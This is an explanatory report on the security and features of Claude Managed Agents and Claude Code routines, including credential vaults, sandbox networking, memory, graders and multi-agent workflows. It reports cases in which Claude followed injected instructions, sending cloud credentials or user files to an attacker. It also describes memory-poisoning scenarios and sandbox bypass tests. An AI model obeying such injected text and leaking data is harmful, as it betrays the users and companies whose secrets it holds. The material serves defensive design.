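A prompt injection is indirect when it reaches the agent through outside material such as emails, documents or code repositories (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The build-repair agent reads source files, error messages and bug reports, and a stranger could have written part of any of these.

According to Anthropic's engineering article, the first version ran in a single container, where a prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

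A common defence is narrow scoping, or giving each token as few permissions as possible. Anthropic still recommends this but did not want to rely on it alone, because it assumes that Claude can't do much harm with a limited token, which may become less true as models improve. For example, a token that can change only one repository may seem safe, but if the company automatically releases whatever is in that repository, a more capable model could use the token to release code. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach prevents theft however capable the model is.

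Claude gave credentials away in an internal security exercise in February 2026, described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so Claude had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably stop such an attack. A Managed Agents application that passes on its customers' messages could face the same problem.

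### What the sandbox isolates

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes tests the company ran from inside a sandbox in April. The sandbox used gVisor, software that intercepts a program's system requests so they don't go directly to the server's operating system.

Claude's commands ran as root, the most powerful user account in Linux, and a standard Linux protection called seccomp was off. Pluto Security considered this a deliberate choice because gVisor provides the isolation. Even a program with full control of the container should not be able to reach another customer's session, the harness or the session log.

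The agent can read the contents of its sandbox. Pluto Security confirmed that Claude could see environment variables, attached files and the system prompt. If a developer pastes a real API key into any of these, an attacker can steal it through prompt injection.

### Network access

An environment has one of two network modes. With `unrestricted`, the default for environments created through the API, code in the sandbox can contact any internet host except those on a general safety blocklist. With `limited`, it can contact only hosts that the developer allows. Anthropic recommends `limited` unless the agent must reach sites that the developer can't list in advance.

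In limited mode, a developer can open access in three ways:

- `allowed_hosts` lists individual hosts. The entry `example.com` does not include `www.example.com`, and `*.example.com` includes every subdomain but not `example.com` itself. Entries can't specify a particular page or function.
- `allow_mcp_servers` opens the hosts of the MCP servers that the agent uses.
- `allow_package_managers` opens a list of public package registries and code-hosting sites. Anthropic maintains this list, which has 36 hosts, including GitHub, GitLab and Docker's registry.

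If the developer sets none of these, the sandbox can't contact any host, but attached files and GitHub repositories stay available. The build team can therefore leave GitHub's main site off its list and still work on its repository. But if the environment installs extra packages, the API requires `allow_package_managers`, which allows access to GitHub and the other 35 hosts.

The two web tools run on Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox. In limited mode, `allowed_hosts` applies to both these tools and code in the sandbox, so adding a site for `web_fetch` also opens it to that code. In unrestricted mode, the environment places no limits on these tools, but developers can give each one its own list of sites.

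A proxy, a server that checks and forwards requests, enforces these rules. Pluto Security tried to bypass it by removing the proxy settings and connecting directly to public addresses. It also tried to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that can reveal details of a server. All these attempts failed. The container could not look up internet addresses for itself, and a separate firewall blocked direct connections.

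### Three ways to use a credential without showing it

Managed Agents handles credentials differently for Git, MCP servers and command-line programs. It keeps those for MCP servers and command-line programs in vaults, usually one for each end user. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a vault holds up to 20 credentials. Developers can replace a secret value, but the API never returns it.

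#### A repository token

Git is the program that records changes to code and exchanges them with a site such as GitHub. The build agent uses its repository token as follows:

1. The team's application supplies the token when it attaches the repository to a session.
2. The service uses the token to copy the repository into the new sandbox.
3. It connects the token to the repository's "remote", the saved address from which Git downloads changes and to which it uploads them.
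4. Claude repairs the build and runs `git push` to upload the change. It doesn't have to supply the token.

Anthropic's engineering article doesn't make clear where the token is after step 3. It describes wiring the token into the "local git remote". Git can store a token as part of a remote's address, in a settings file inside the repository's folder. If the service did this, any code in the sandbox could read the token, even though Claude never needed to handle it.

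*Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own guidance but is hosted on an outside site, gives more detail. It says that the token never enters the container and that a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to Git requests after they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* confirms that API responses never include the token but doesn't explain where the service stores it.

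The proxy is the more likely explanation because Anthropic's engineers also write that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox. A team that needs to be certain can check by attaching a test repository with a token that gives access to nothing else, then looking for the token in Git's settings.

The token's permissions matter wherever it is stored. Anthropic's page lists GitHub's broad `repo` permission both for copying a private repository and for creating pull requests. The developer reference describes tokens with narrower permissions, which can allow reading without writing. An agent that only reviews code should have a read-only token. The build agent needs write access, but the team can limit its token to a single repository.

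#### An MCP credential

To comment on GitHub, the build agent uses an MCP server and a credential from the vault:

1. The team stores an access token in a vault, together with the address of GitHub's MCP server.
2. The application names the vault when it creates the session.
3. Claude calls the comment tool. The call goes to a dedicated proxy with a separate token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy finds the vault credential for that server and uses it to make the request.
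5. Claude receives the result without the credential.

The harness never receives the credential either, so an injection in the build log can't get it from the sandbox or from Claude's context window.

Many of these tokens use OAuth, a standard that lets an application access someone's account without knowing the password. OAuth access tokens often expire, so developers can also store a refresh token, which Anthropic uses to get new access tokens automatically. The service checks the vault periodically during a session, so replacing or deleting a credential takes effect without a restart.

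If no credential matches the server's address, the service tries to connect without one. If several vaults have a match, it uses the one the application listed first. An application that lists vaults in the wrong order could therefore act through the wrong account.

#### An environment variable

Many command-line programs read their API key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a program. In April, using such a program meant putting the real key in the sandbox, where Claude could read it. Anthropic later added a safer method, which VibeCodeHQ (2026) dates to June 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Notion's and Sentry's command-line programs among those that work with it.

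Suppose that the build team wants its agent to look up errors in Sentry, a service that records software faults:

1. The team stores its Sentry key in a vault, with the variable name `SENTRY_AUTH_TOKEN` and the allowed host `sentry.io`.
2. The service creates this variable in the sandbox but gives it a meaningless placeholder as its value.
3. Claude runs Sentry's program, which puts the placeholder in its request.
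4. When the request leaves the sandbox, the service checks its destination. If the host is allowed, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. Sentry receives a normal request and returns the errors.

If an attacker makes the agent send the variable to another website, the website receives only the placeholder. dsebastien's *Claude Managed Agents Environments* points out that the real key goes out only if both the credential and the environment allow the host. Anthropic's *Credentials* limits each credential to 16 host entries. Developers can instead allow a credential on every host that the environment permits, but this gives an attacker many more places to send the key.

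Developers should also choose where in a request the service may insert the key. By default, it replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body, which holds the content. If the agent included the placeholder in a comment or document, body replacement could put the real key into that text. Most services read keys from a header, so developers can usually turn off body replacement.

Some programs don't work with placeholders. A program may reject the placeholder because it doesn't look like a valid key, or it may use the key to calculate a signature, as some Amazon Web Services tools do. Other programs exchange the key for a temporary token, and that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic advises developers to make this exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

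The three methods differ as follows:

| | Repository token | MCP credential | Environment variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Git | MCP tools | Command-line programs and direct API calls |
| What the sandbox contains | Probably no token | No credential | A placeholder |
| What adds the real credential | Probably a Git proxy | The MCP proxy | The network boundary |
| Main limit on its use | The token's permissions | The server's address and the token's permissions | The allowed hosts and the key's permissions |

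Claude Code's cloud sessions have a similar feature called network secrets. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, a proxy adds these keys to a request after it leaves the session's virtual machine. Customers who run their own sandboxes for Managed Agents must provide their own proxy to replace placeholders.

### What an injected agent can still do

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a package's error message and the build agent follows them. The team has stored its GitHub and Sentry credentials in a vault, chosen limited networking and allowed the package hosts. The repository token has write access.

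| What the attacker wants | What happens | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a vault credential | The agent has no credential to copy | The vault |
| The source code, sent to an unknown website | The proxy blocks the request | Limited networking |
| The source code, sent to an account on a permitted site | This may work | Fewer permitted hosts, or approval for `bash` |
| A harmful change to the repository | The agent can upload one | A read-only token where possible, and review before merging |
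| Private information in a GitHub comment | The call waits for approval | The default policy for MCP tools |
| Changes to the team's data in Sentry | This may work if the key allows changes | A key that can only read |

Stealing a key is often worse than misusing the agent's access, because a stolen key works from anywhere until someone cancels it, perhaps weeks later. An attacker who can only misuse the agent's access needs a running session, which the team can interrupt, and most of the attacker's actions pass through tool calls that the service records. But one harmful change to the code can do lasting damage, so narrow permissions are still important.

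Approval prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Leaks can also be hard to spot in the session log, because a request that sends data to a permitted service can look like any other successful call.

#### A leak through a permitted site

Anthropic learned from an outside report on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, that attackers can steal data through a permitted host. Cowork's list of permitted hosts included `api.anthropic.com` because the product needs Anthropic's API. An attacker could put hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key in a file that a user gave to Cowork. Claude followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy let the files through because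 their destination was on the list.

Anthropic now treats allowing a host as allowing everything the agent can do there. It fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token. The documentation on Managed Agents environments doesn't describe an equivalent check.

The same reasoning applies to GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account. The dsebastien notes warn that an injected agent could send files out through the package hosts, and suggest blocking those hosts if the environment doesn't install packages. If it does install packages, the team can require approval for `bash` or use the `auto` policy.

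### How often do injections succeed?

Anthropic also trains Claude to resist injected instructions and publishes test results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The most detailed recent figures are for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026.

The main test is a benchmark of indirect prompt injections that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and the AI testing bodies of the British and US governments. According to TechFeed, it contains 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a graphical interface. Its 1,130 attacks are general enough to use in many situations. It replaced an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

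| Test | Model | Attack success rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100 | |
| Indirect injection benchmark | Opus 5 | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% after 15 | Opus 4.8: 0.5% and 5.5% |
| Browser agents, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0% | |
| Coding agents, 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5 | 0.41% | Opus 4.8: 2.09% |

The browser result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The coding result comes from Digital Applied (2026), which took it from the June system card for Claude Fable 5. Attackers could adapt their methods in the Agent Red Teaming test and the coding test.

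The improvement over Opus 4.8 is large, but the remaining risk matters for an agent that reads strangers' text all day. A rate of 0.2% means one attack in 500 succeeds. Anyone who can file one bug report can probably file 15, and after 15 attempts the success rate against Opus 5 rises to one in 50.

The browser result does not rule out successful attacks on browser agents. If attacks succeeded in 1% of such scenarios, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still show no successes more than a quarter of the time.

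Real attacks may be easier or harder to resist than those in the tests. Most attackers are less skilled than Gray Swan's testers, but a determined one can study a particular agent and write an attack for it. The tests also measure the models alone, not a Managed Agents session with its network settings and permission policies. Anthropic writes that protection in the model will never be completely effective.

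Anthropic has released newer models since July, so the figures for Opus 5 don't describe its latest ones. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of September's system card, reports that resistance to indirect injections improved again that month. The November card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on the subject, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What outside reviewers criticised

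Two outside reviews appeared soon after the April launch. Pluto Security tested the service from inside, and hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* compared its features with a security checklist. Both considered the vault the service's strongest protection. Both reviewers could benefit from pointing out gaps, since Pluto Security sells security services and hi120ki released a tool for managing vaults, but readers can check most of their criticisms against Anthropic's documentation.

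#### Permissive defaults

Pluto Security's main practical criticism was of the defaults for tools, approvals and internet access. Together, these defaults would let a successful injection run any command and send the results anywhere. The company's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* calls limited networking the most effective change a developer can make. It also advises developers to turn off every tool, then enable only the ones the agent needs.

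Anthropic has since published a list of the risks of unrestricted networking, in which it warns developers not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control. This partly answers Pluto Security's complaint that the documentation had no dedicated security guidance. But developers still have to choose the safer settings themselves.

#### Hosts missing from the developer's list

Pluto Security allowed one host, `api.github.com`, and found that the sandbox's network token permitted six more, including Anthropic's API, an Anthropic test server and `sentry.io`. The company later said such additions were expected, because the sandbox has to communicate with Anthropic's systems, but warned customers to include them in their risk assessments.

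Anthropic's current documentation states that limited mode allows only hosts the developer adds, and it doesn't mention these six. Anthropic may have removed them, or may still allow them without counting them as part of the developer's list. A customer with strict rules about where data can go should ask Anthropic or test whether the agent can still reach them.

Any program in the sandbox could also read the network token, which contained the list of permitted hosts and the customer's organisation identifier. An attacker could use the list to choose where to send data. But the proxy rejected the token when Pluto Security tried it from another container.

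The proxy decrypts outbound traffic to inspect it, so Anthropic can see what the agent sends. The service presumably needs this access to replace placeholders with real keys. Customers who can't accept that access have to run the sandbox themselves.

#### Shared vaults

hi120ki's most serious criticism concerns companies in which several people use the same workspace, the part of an Anthropic account that holds agents and vaults. Anyone with an API key for the workspace can use any vault in it. Suppose that a personnel manager stores a token for the company's confidential staff records. An engineer could start a session with that vault, and the agent would read the records with the manager's permissions.

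Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem because a program uses one person's authority on behalf of another. The Console warns users about it when they save a credential, but in April the service had no built-in way to prevent it.

hi120ki recommends giving only administrators access to the Console and letting everyone else register credentials through a separate interface. The application should then choose the vault from the identity of the person who has logged in, and never let the user specify one. Separate workspaces for teams with different access would also reduce the risk.

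#### Missing checks and controls

In April, Pluto Security found no sign that Managed Agents had a separate system to scan tool results for prompt injections or check Claude's actions, as Claude Code's auto mode had. Claude itself refused to follow the injections Pluto tried. Managed Agents now has an optional `auto` permission policy that checks actions too.

The reviewers also found several smaller gaps:

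| Criticism | What a customer can do |
|---|---|
| The vault can't reduce an OAuth token's permissions | Request fewer permissions when creating the token, and turn off MCP tools the agent doesn't need |
| Customers can't install software to monitor processes inside Anthropic's sandboxes | Review the recorded tool calls, or host the sandbox |
| Developers can filter messages to the agent but can't easily filter what it produces from hostile tool results | Limit its tools and network access, and require approval for important actions |
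| One API key gives access to every agent and session in a workspace | Restrict who has the key |

Customers who host the sandbox themselves have more control, but Anthropic's *Security model* makes them responsible for securing the sandbox software and restricting the sandbox's network access. A company that moves its sandboxes off Anthropic's servers without setting up a firewall could have less protection than before.

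## Can an agent check its work, remember and share a task?

In the build repair, one agent worked in a single session, and the team had to check the result. Managed Agents also has features that evaluate an agent's work, carry notes from one session to the next and divide a task among several agents. Anthropic added these features in stages, and announced several at its San Francisco developer conference in May, according to its *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap*. *Anthropic adds dreaming & multiagent tools for Claude* (Tarre, 2026) lists the status of each that week.

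| Feature | Launch in 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | April 8 on request, May 6 for all developers | Beta |
| Memory | April 23 | Beta |
| Dreaming | May 6 on request | Research preview |
| Delegation to other agents | April 8 on request, May 6 for all developers | Beta |
| Dynamic workflows | October 9 | Beta |

### Outcomes

Agents are "good at producing things that look done", write Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, an example published by Anthropic. With outcomes, the developer describes the result in advance and the service checks each attempt against that description. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* sets out the cycle:

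1. The application sends a `user.define_outcome` event with the task and a rubric, a list of criteria for the result. The agent starts work immediately.
2. When the agent has produced something, the harness starts a separate grader, which scores each criterion.
3. If the work falls short, the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again.
4. The cycle ends when the work meets the rubric or the agent has used up its iterations. The default limit is 3 and the maximum is 20.

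For the build repair, the rubric might require that `make build` finishes without errors, that every existing test is still there and passes, and that only files in the `src` folder change. Anthropic recommends specific criteria like these because vague ones, such as "The data looks good", produce unreliable grades. A developer without a rubric can show Claude a good example of the finished work, ask what makes it good and turn the answer into criteria.

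Each evaluation has one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The work meets the rubric | The session becomes idle |
| `needs_revision` | The work falls short | The agent tries again |
| `max_iterations_reached` | The agent has no attempts left | The agent has one last turn, then the session becomes idle |
| `failed` | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task | The session becomes idle |
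| `interrupted` | Someone stopped the session | The developer can set a new outcome |

An agent that tries three times and never repairs the build ends with `max_iterations_reached`, not `failed`. The grader doesn't run again after the agent's last turn, so it won't check changes made in that turn. An application should read the result before it uses the work.

#### Who does the grading?

The grader works in its own context window. It receives the rubric and the work but not the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect the grade. Nowicki and Bhat's grader, which keeps nothing from earlier rounds, checks a research brief by opening every web address it cites and comparing the quotations with the pages.

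Anthropic's guide doesn't name the grader's model or list the grader's tools. Developers can read the grader's explanation but not its reasoning. The grader is probably a Claude model too, in which case it may miss the same things as the agent. It also can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out, so developers still need to run the build themselves.

#### The ten-point result

Anthropic's evidence for outcomes is an internal test. In April, Anthropic reported that Managed Agents raised success on structured file generation by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In May, it credited the 10 points to outcomes specifically and reported that task success rose 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint presentations.

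Anthropic hasn't published the number of tasks, the model or the success rate before the change. Without that starting rate, the later percentages are ambiguous. For example, if the agent had succeeded on 60% of presentations, a gain of 10.1% could mean a new rate of 70% or 66%, depending on whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. "Up to" means that 10 points was the best case, not the average.

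The company doesn't describe the standard prompting loop either. If it allowed only one attempt, some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from the grader's advice. The result would also mean less if the same kind of grader both guided the revisions and judged the final files. The test makes it plausible that outcomes help with documents that have clear requirements, but a team can't use it to predict its own gain.

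### Memory

An agent starts each new session without any knowledge of earlier ones and doesn't read their logs. A memory store is a collection of text files that the agent can use across many sessions. The files might contain a user's preferences, a project's conventions or the agent's past mistakes.

According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the service places each store in the sandbox as a folder under `/mnt/memory/` and adds a note about it to the system prompt. The agent reads and edits the files with its ordinary tools. After the build repair, for example, it might record that the tests need a running database, so that the next session could start the database first instead of rediscovering the problem.

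In June, Anthropic allowed up to 2,000 memories per store, 100 kB per memory and eight stores per session. Developers have to attach a store when they create the session. By default, the agent can read and write to the store, but developers can make it read-only.

Every change to a memory creates a permanent version of it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that developers can see which agent and session a memory came from, restore an earlier version or remove content from the history.

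The same announcement includes figures from customers. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reported 97% fewer errors on its agents' first attempts and 27% lower cost. Wisedocs, which processes documents, sped up its checks by 30%. The figures come without a description of the tasks or the comparison, so they are better read as examples of use than as measurements of memory's effect.

### Dreaming

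A store becomes untidy as agents add to it. One session records that the tests need a database, another records the same thing in different words, and a third notes that they no longer need one. Dreaming is a separate job in which Claude reorganises the store. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes three steps:

1. The developer chooses one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions.
2. Claude reads the store and the transcripts of those sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.
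3. The job produces a new store. The developer can inspect it, then attach it to future sessions or delete it.

Developers can give the job general instructions, such as to focus on coding style. Instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so developers should correct individual entries directly.

By default, a dream doesn't modify the original store. The guide says it never does, but Anthropic's *Create a Dream* documents a setting, `update_existing`, that writes the result into the original store. This setting saves the developer a step but removes the chance to review the changes before other sessions can read them.

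The legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. A completion rate can rise sixfold only if it starts at about 17% or lower, so Harvey was probably testing tasks that its agents mostly failed without dreaming. An agent that already completes most of its tasks has much less to gain.

### How a bad memory can persist

A prompt injection normally affects one session, but with memory it can affect later ones too. Suppose a stranger files a bug report that tells the build agent to record a rule that it must always download a certain script before running the tests. The agent writes the rule to its memory store. The team closes the report the next day, but every later session that uses the store can still read the rule. Anthropic warns that the agent will treat such text as trusted memory.

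LatticeFlow AI's *Memory Store Content*, a page about a tool that scans these stores, has a similar example with two memories. One contains an instruction to send users who ask about payments to an attacker's checkout page, and the other is a harmless note about formatting.

A memory can also be wrong even when no attacker is involved. The build agent might see a test fail twice for unrelated reasons and record that the test is unreliable. In later sessions, it would ignore the test's failures even when a real fault caused them.

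Dreaming could remove such errors if it detects that later sessions contradict a memory. But it could also spread them, because it gives priority to the latest value, so a recent false entry could replace an older correct one. The new store starts as a copy of the old one, so a planted memory can end up in both, and a team that finds it in one has to search the other. These risks follow from the design, and Anthropic hasn't published tests of how often they occur.

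Teams can reduce these risks by making reference material read-only and giving each customer a separate store. They can also leave dreaming on its default setting and read the new store before using it. An agent that reads text from strangers should have write access only if it needs to remember something.

### Several agents in one session

A lead agent can delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. Each works in its own thread, which has a separate conversation history and event stream. In the build repair, the lead agent might ask one subagent to fix the import error and another to write a test for it:

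1. The lead agent sends each subagent its task. An `agent.thread_message_sent` event records each message.
2. The subagents work at the same time.
3. Each subagent reports back, and an `agent.thread_message_received` event appears in the lead agent's thread.
4. The lead agent can send a follow-up question. The subagent still has its earlier conversation, so it doesn't have to start again.

A subagent can be a saved agent with its own model, instructions and tools, or one that the lead agent defines during the session. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the second kind uses the lead agent's model, tools and MCP servers.

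| Shared by all agents in the session | Separate for each agent |
|---|---|
| The sandbox and its files | Conversation history |
| Vault credentials | System prompt |
| The session's spending limit | For saved agents, the model, tools, MCP servers and skills |

Subagents share files, so two of them can edit the same file and undo each other's changes unless the lead agent gives them different files, as it should. They also share the sandbox's 8 GB of memory, which several simultaneous builds could exhaust. Every thread can use the vault's credentials, but a saved agent can reach only the MCP servers in its own configuration. A team that relies on this restriction has to turn off agents that the lead agent defines itself.

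Delegation also lets developers combine cheap and expensive models. The writing service Spiral uses Claude Haiku, a smaller model, to receive requests and ask questions, and subagents running the more capable Claude Opus to write the drafts. Spiral then uses an outcome to check each draft against the company's editorial principles. Alternatively, one agent can do all the work and consult a stronger model, called an advisor, for planning and review.

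A lead agent can have up to 25 subagent threads at a time. Idle threads count toward this limit, so once it has 25, it can't start another until the developer archives one. The lead agent can choose from a list of up to 20 saved agents and run several copies of each, but subagents can't delegate further.

### Dynamic workflows

A lead agent that supervises 200 subagents in this way would exceed the thread limit, and their reports would fill its context window. With a dynamic workflow, Claude instead writes a program that starts the agents, passes results between them and combines the output. The server runs the program in the background while the lead agent keeps talking to the user.

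The program divides the work into phases. To review 200 contracts, for example, it could assign one agent to each contract in the first phase, have other agents look for missed problems in the second, and merge the findings in the third. Developers can follow the phases as events and read each agent's thread. But the lead agent can't send these agents follow-up messages, and the server archives their threads by the end of the run.

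Claude decides when to start a workflow, based on the user's message and the system prompt. It doesn't need approval first, although permission policies still apply to the tools the agents use. A developer can tell Claude to describe its plan and wait, but nothing enforces that instruction. Interrupting the session doesn't end a workflow, according to Anthropic's event reference.

Workflows are a recent addition. The May version of Anthropic's guide, *Multiagent sessions*, covered only delegation to agents the developer had listed. Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) points out that moving an agent from the old configuration to the new one also turns workflows on, unless the developer disables them in the same update.

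A single run can coordinate up to 1,000 agents in parallel, according to *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. That may be the total for a run, not the number working at once. A similar feature in Claude Code is limited to 1,000 agents per run and 16 at a time, according to allthings.how.

### When does dividing a task save time?

Suppose that a team wants to replace an outdated date library in 40 files. It can use one agent, or a lead agent with eight subagents that edit five files each. All the numbers here are invented for illustration:

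- An agent needs 10 minutes to read the shared code and the new library's instructions.
- Each file takes 3 minutes to edit.
- One agent needs 5 minutes for a final check. The lead agent needs 15, because it also has to resolve differences between the subagents' edits.
- The lead agent spends 10 minutes planning before the subagents start.

One agent takes 10 + 120 + 5 = 135 minutes. The group takes 10 minutes to plan, 10 to read, 15 to edit and 15 to check, or 50 minutes in total. The group finishes 85 minutes sooner but does 225 minutes of work, because all eight subagents have to read the same material.

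| Task | One agent | Lead agent and eight subagents | Total work by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent files, 3 minutes each | 135 minutes | 50 minutes | 225 minutes |
| Independent files, 30 seconds each | 35 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 125 minutes |
| Files that depend on one another, 3 minutes each | 135 minutes | 155 minutes | 225 minutes |

When the edits are quick, planning and duplicated reading take at least as much time as the subagents save by splitting the work. Under these assumptions, eight subagents save time only if the editing would take one agent more than about 23 minutes. If each edit depends on the one before, the subagents have to wait for each other and are slower than one agent.

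Adding agents saves less and less time. A workflow with one agent for each of the 40 independent files would take 38 minutes, only 12 minutes less than with eight subagents, but would require 545 minutes of work in total. No number of agents could finish in under 35 minutes, because planning, reading and checking take that long.

### What comparisons have found

Anthropic tested dynamic workflows on a task that is easy to divide. 杨 reports that the company hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. A single agent found 14 to 27 of them per run (39% at best), while a workflow consistently found 66 (94%). The report doesn't give the model, the number of runs, the cost or the number of false alarms. A workflow also does far more work than one agent, so a fairer comparison would give the single agent the same budget, perhaps by running it many times and combining the results.

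Anthropic's earlier research system had a similar advantage. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a group of agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. In a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, which suggests that groups do better largely because they use more tokens. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks harder to divide among agents than research.

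*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) controlled for this by giving single agents and groups the same tools and token budgets. It compared 180 combinations of model, task and group structure. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate questions, a group with a lead agent did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Groups also tended to add little once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The study used 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better, but they also solve more tasks alone.

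## How do routines run Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard?

Each run of a routine is a cloud session, which is a Claude Code session on Anthropic's servers. A schedule, another program or a GitHub event starts the run, so the user has to decide in advance what Claude should do and what it may use.

### The parts of a routine

Anthropic's guide to routines describes what the user has to choose:

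| Part | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions for every run | None |
| Repositories | The code that Claude works on, copied afresh for each run | None |
| Environment | Internet access, environment variables and a setup script | Access to package registries, cloud providers' APIs and common development sites |
| Connectors | The outside services that Claude can use, such as Slack | Every service the user has connected |
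| Triggers | What starts a run | None |

The user also picks a model. Anthropic considers the prompt the most important part, because Claude has to work from it alone. The prompt should state what to do and what a good result looks like. "Improve the tests" is too vague. A better prompt might be "Find one test that fails intermittently, fix it and open a draft pull request. If there isn't one, post 'none found' in the team's channel."

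People can create a routine on the web, in Claude's desktop app or by typing `/schedule` in Claude Code. Each routine belongs to one person's account and can't be shared with teammates. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn routines off for everyone.

Two days before the April launch, Anthropic's documentation described a simpler version, called "scheduled tasks", that could only run on a schedule. The launch added the other two triggers and renamed the feature "routines". Anthropic later returned to "scheduled tasks", which is the current name.

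### Two alternatives on the user's computer

Claude Code can also repeat work on the user's own machine, with Desktop scheduled tasks or the `/loop` command.

| | Routine | Desktop scheduled task | `/loop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| What must stay on | Nothing | The desktop app and the computer | A Claude Code session |
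| Files it works on | A new copy from GitHub | A local folder | The session's local files |
| Shortest interval | One hour | One hour in the form, less if Claude sets the schedule | One minute |
| When it ends | When the user turns it off | When the user turns it off | After seven days |

Unlike a routine, a Desktop task can see changes that the user hasn't yet uploaded to GitHub. But the task skips its run if the computer is asleep. According to Anthropic's guide to these tasks, the app makes up only the most recent missed run when the computer wakes, so a review planned for 9 a.m. might start at 11 p.m.

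The `/loop` command suits shorter jobs, such as checking a software release every ten minutes. If Claude is busy when a run comes due, the run waits until Claude has finished. Recurring prompts expire after a week so that a forgotten loop can't continue forever.

### What starts a run

One routine can have several triggers. For example, a code-review routine could run every night and also whenever someone opens a pull request.

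#### A schedule

Users can choose a preset schedule, such as hourly, daily or weekly, or write a cron expression. The service rejects any expression that would run the routine more than once an hour. A run set for exactly 9:00 can start several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests a time such as 9:07 when the start time matters.

Presets use the user's local time, but a plain cron expression uses UTC, so `0 9 * * 1-5` starts a run at 5 a.m. in New York in summer and 4 a.m. in winter. To avoid this, the user can keep the time-zone prefix if the form supplies one.

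A routine can also run just once, for example to remove a feature's temporary code a week after its release. The routine then turns itself off.

#### A request from another program

Each routine can have its own web address, ending in `/fire`, and its own access token. Another program can start a run by sending a POST request with the token to that address. The request can include up to 65,536 characters of text, such as an error report.

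The token works for one routine only and can't read anything from the account, according to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*. The website shows it once, so the user has to save it immediately. Generating a new token cancels the old one.

The server replies as soon as it has created the session. The reply contains a link where a person can watch the work, but it doesn't contain Claude's answer. A program that needs the answer has to get it another way, such as from a pull request or a Slack message.

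#### A GitHub event

A routine can respond to events in a repository, such as a new pull request or a release. The user first has to install the Claude GitHub App on that repository. The `/web-setup` command in Claude Code lets Claude clone the repository but doesn't deliver events.

Filters narrow down which pull requests start a run, and a pull request must match all of them. Anthropic gives these examples:

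- The target branch is `main` and the source branch's name contains `auth-provider`. This selects changes to the login code for a closer review.
- The pull request is not a draft.
- The pull request has the label `needs-backport`, which a maintainer adds to request a copy of the change for another branch.

The label filter can also improve security. A stranger can open a pull request in a public repository but normally can't add a label, so a maintainer sees the request before the routine runs.

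Filters that use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, must match the whole field. The pattern `hotfix` matches only a title that is just that word. To match the word anywhere in a title, the user can write `.*hotfix.*` or choose the "contains" filter.

Each event starts a new session, so two updates to the same pull request produce two separate runs. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had instead promised one session per pull request, which would keep receiving comments and test failures. A separate Claude Code feature, auto-fix, now follows pull requests this way.

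#### Limits on the number of runs

At launch, routines were limited to 5 runs a day on the Pro plan, 15 on Max and 25 on Team and Enterprise, and users could pay for more. Anthropic now sets hourly limits for each kind of trigger, and users can't pay to exceed them. A routine accepts up to 30 requests an hour, including clicks on its "Run now" button, and an account can make 100 API requests an hour across all its routines. Runs also count towards the subscription's ordinary usage limits, which users running long tasks may reach first.

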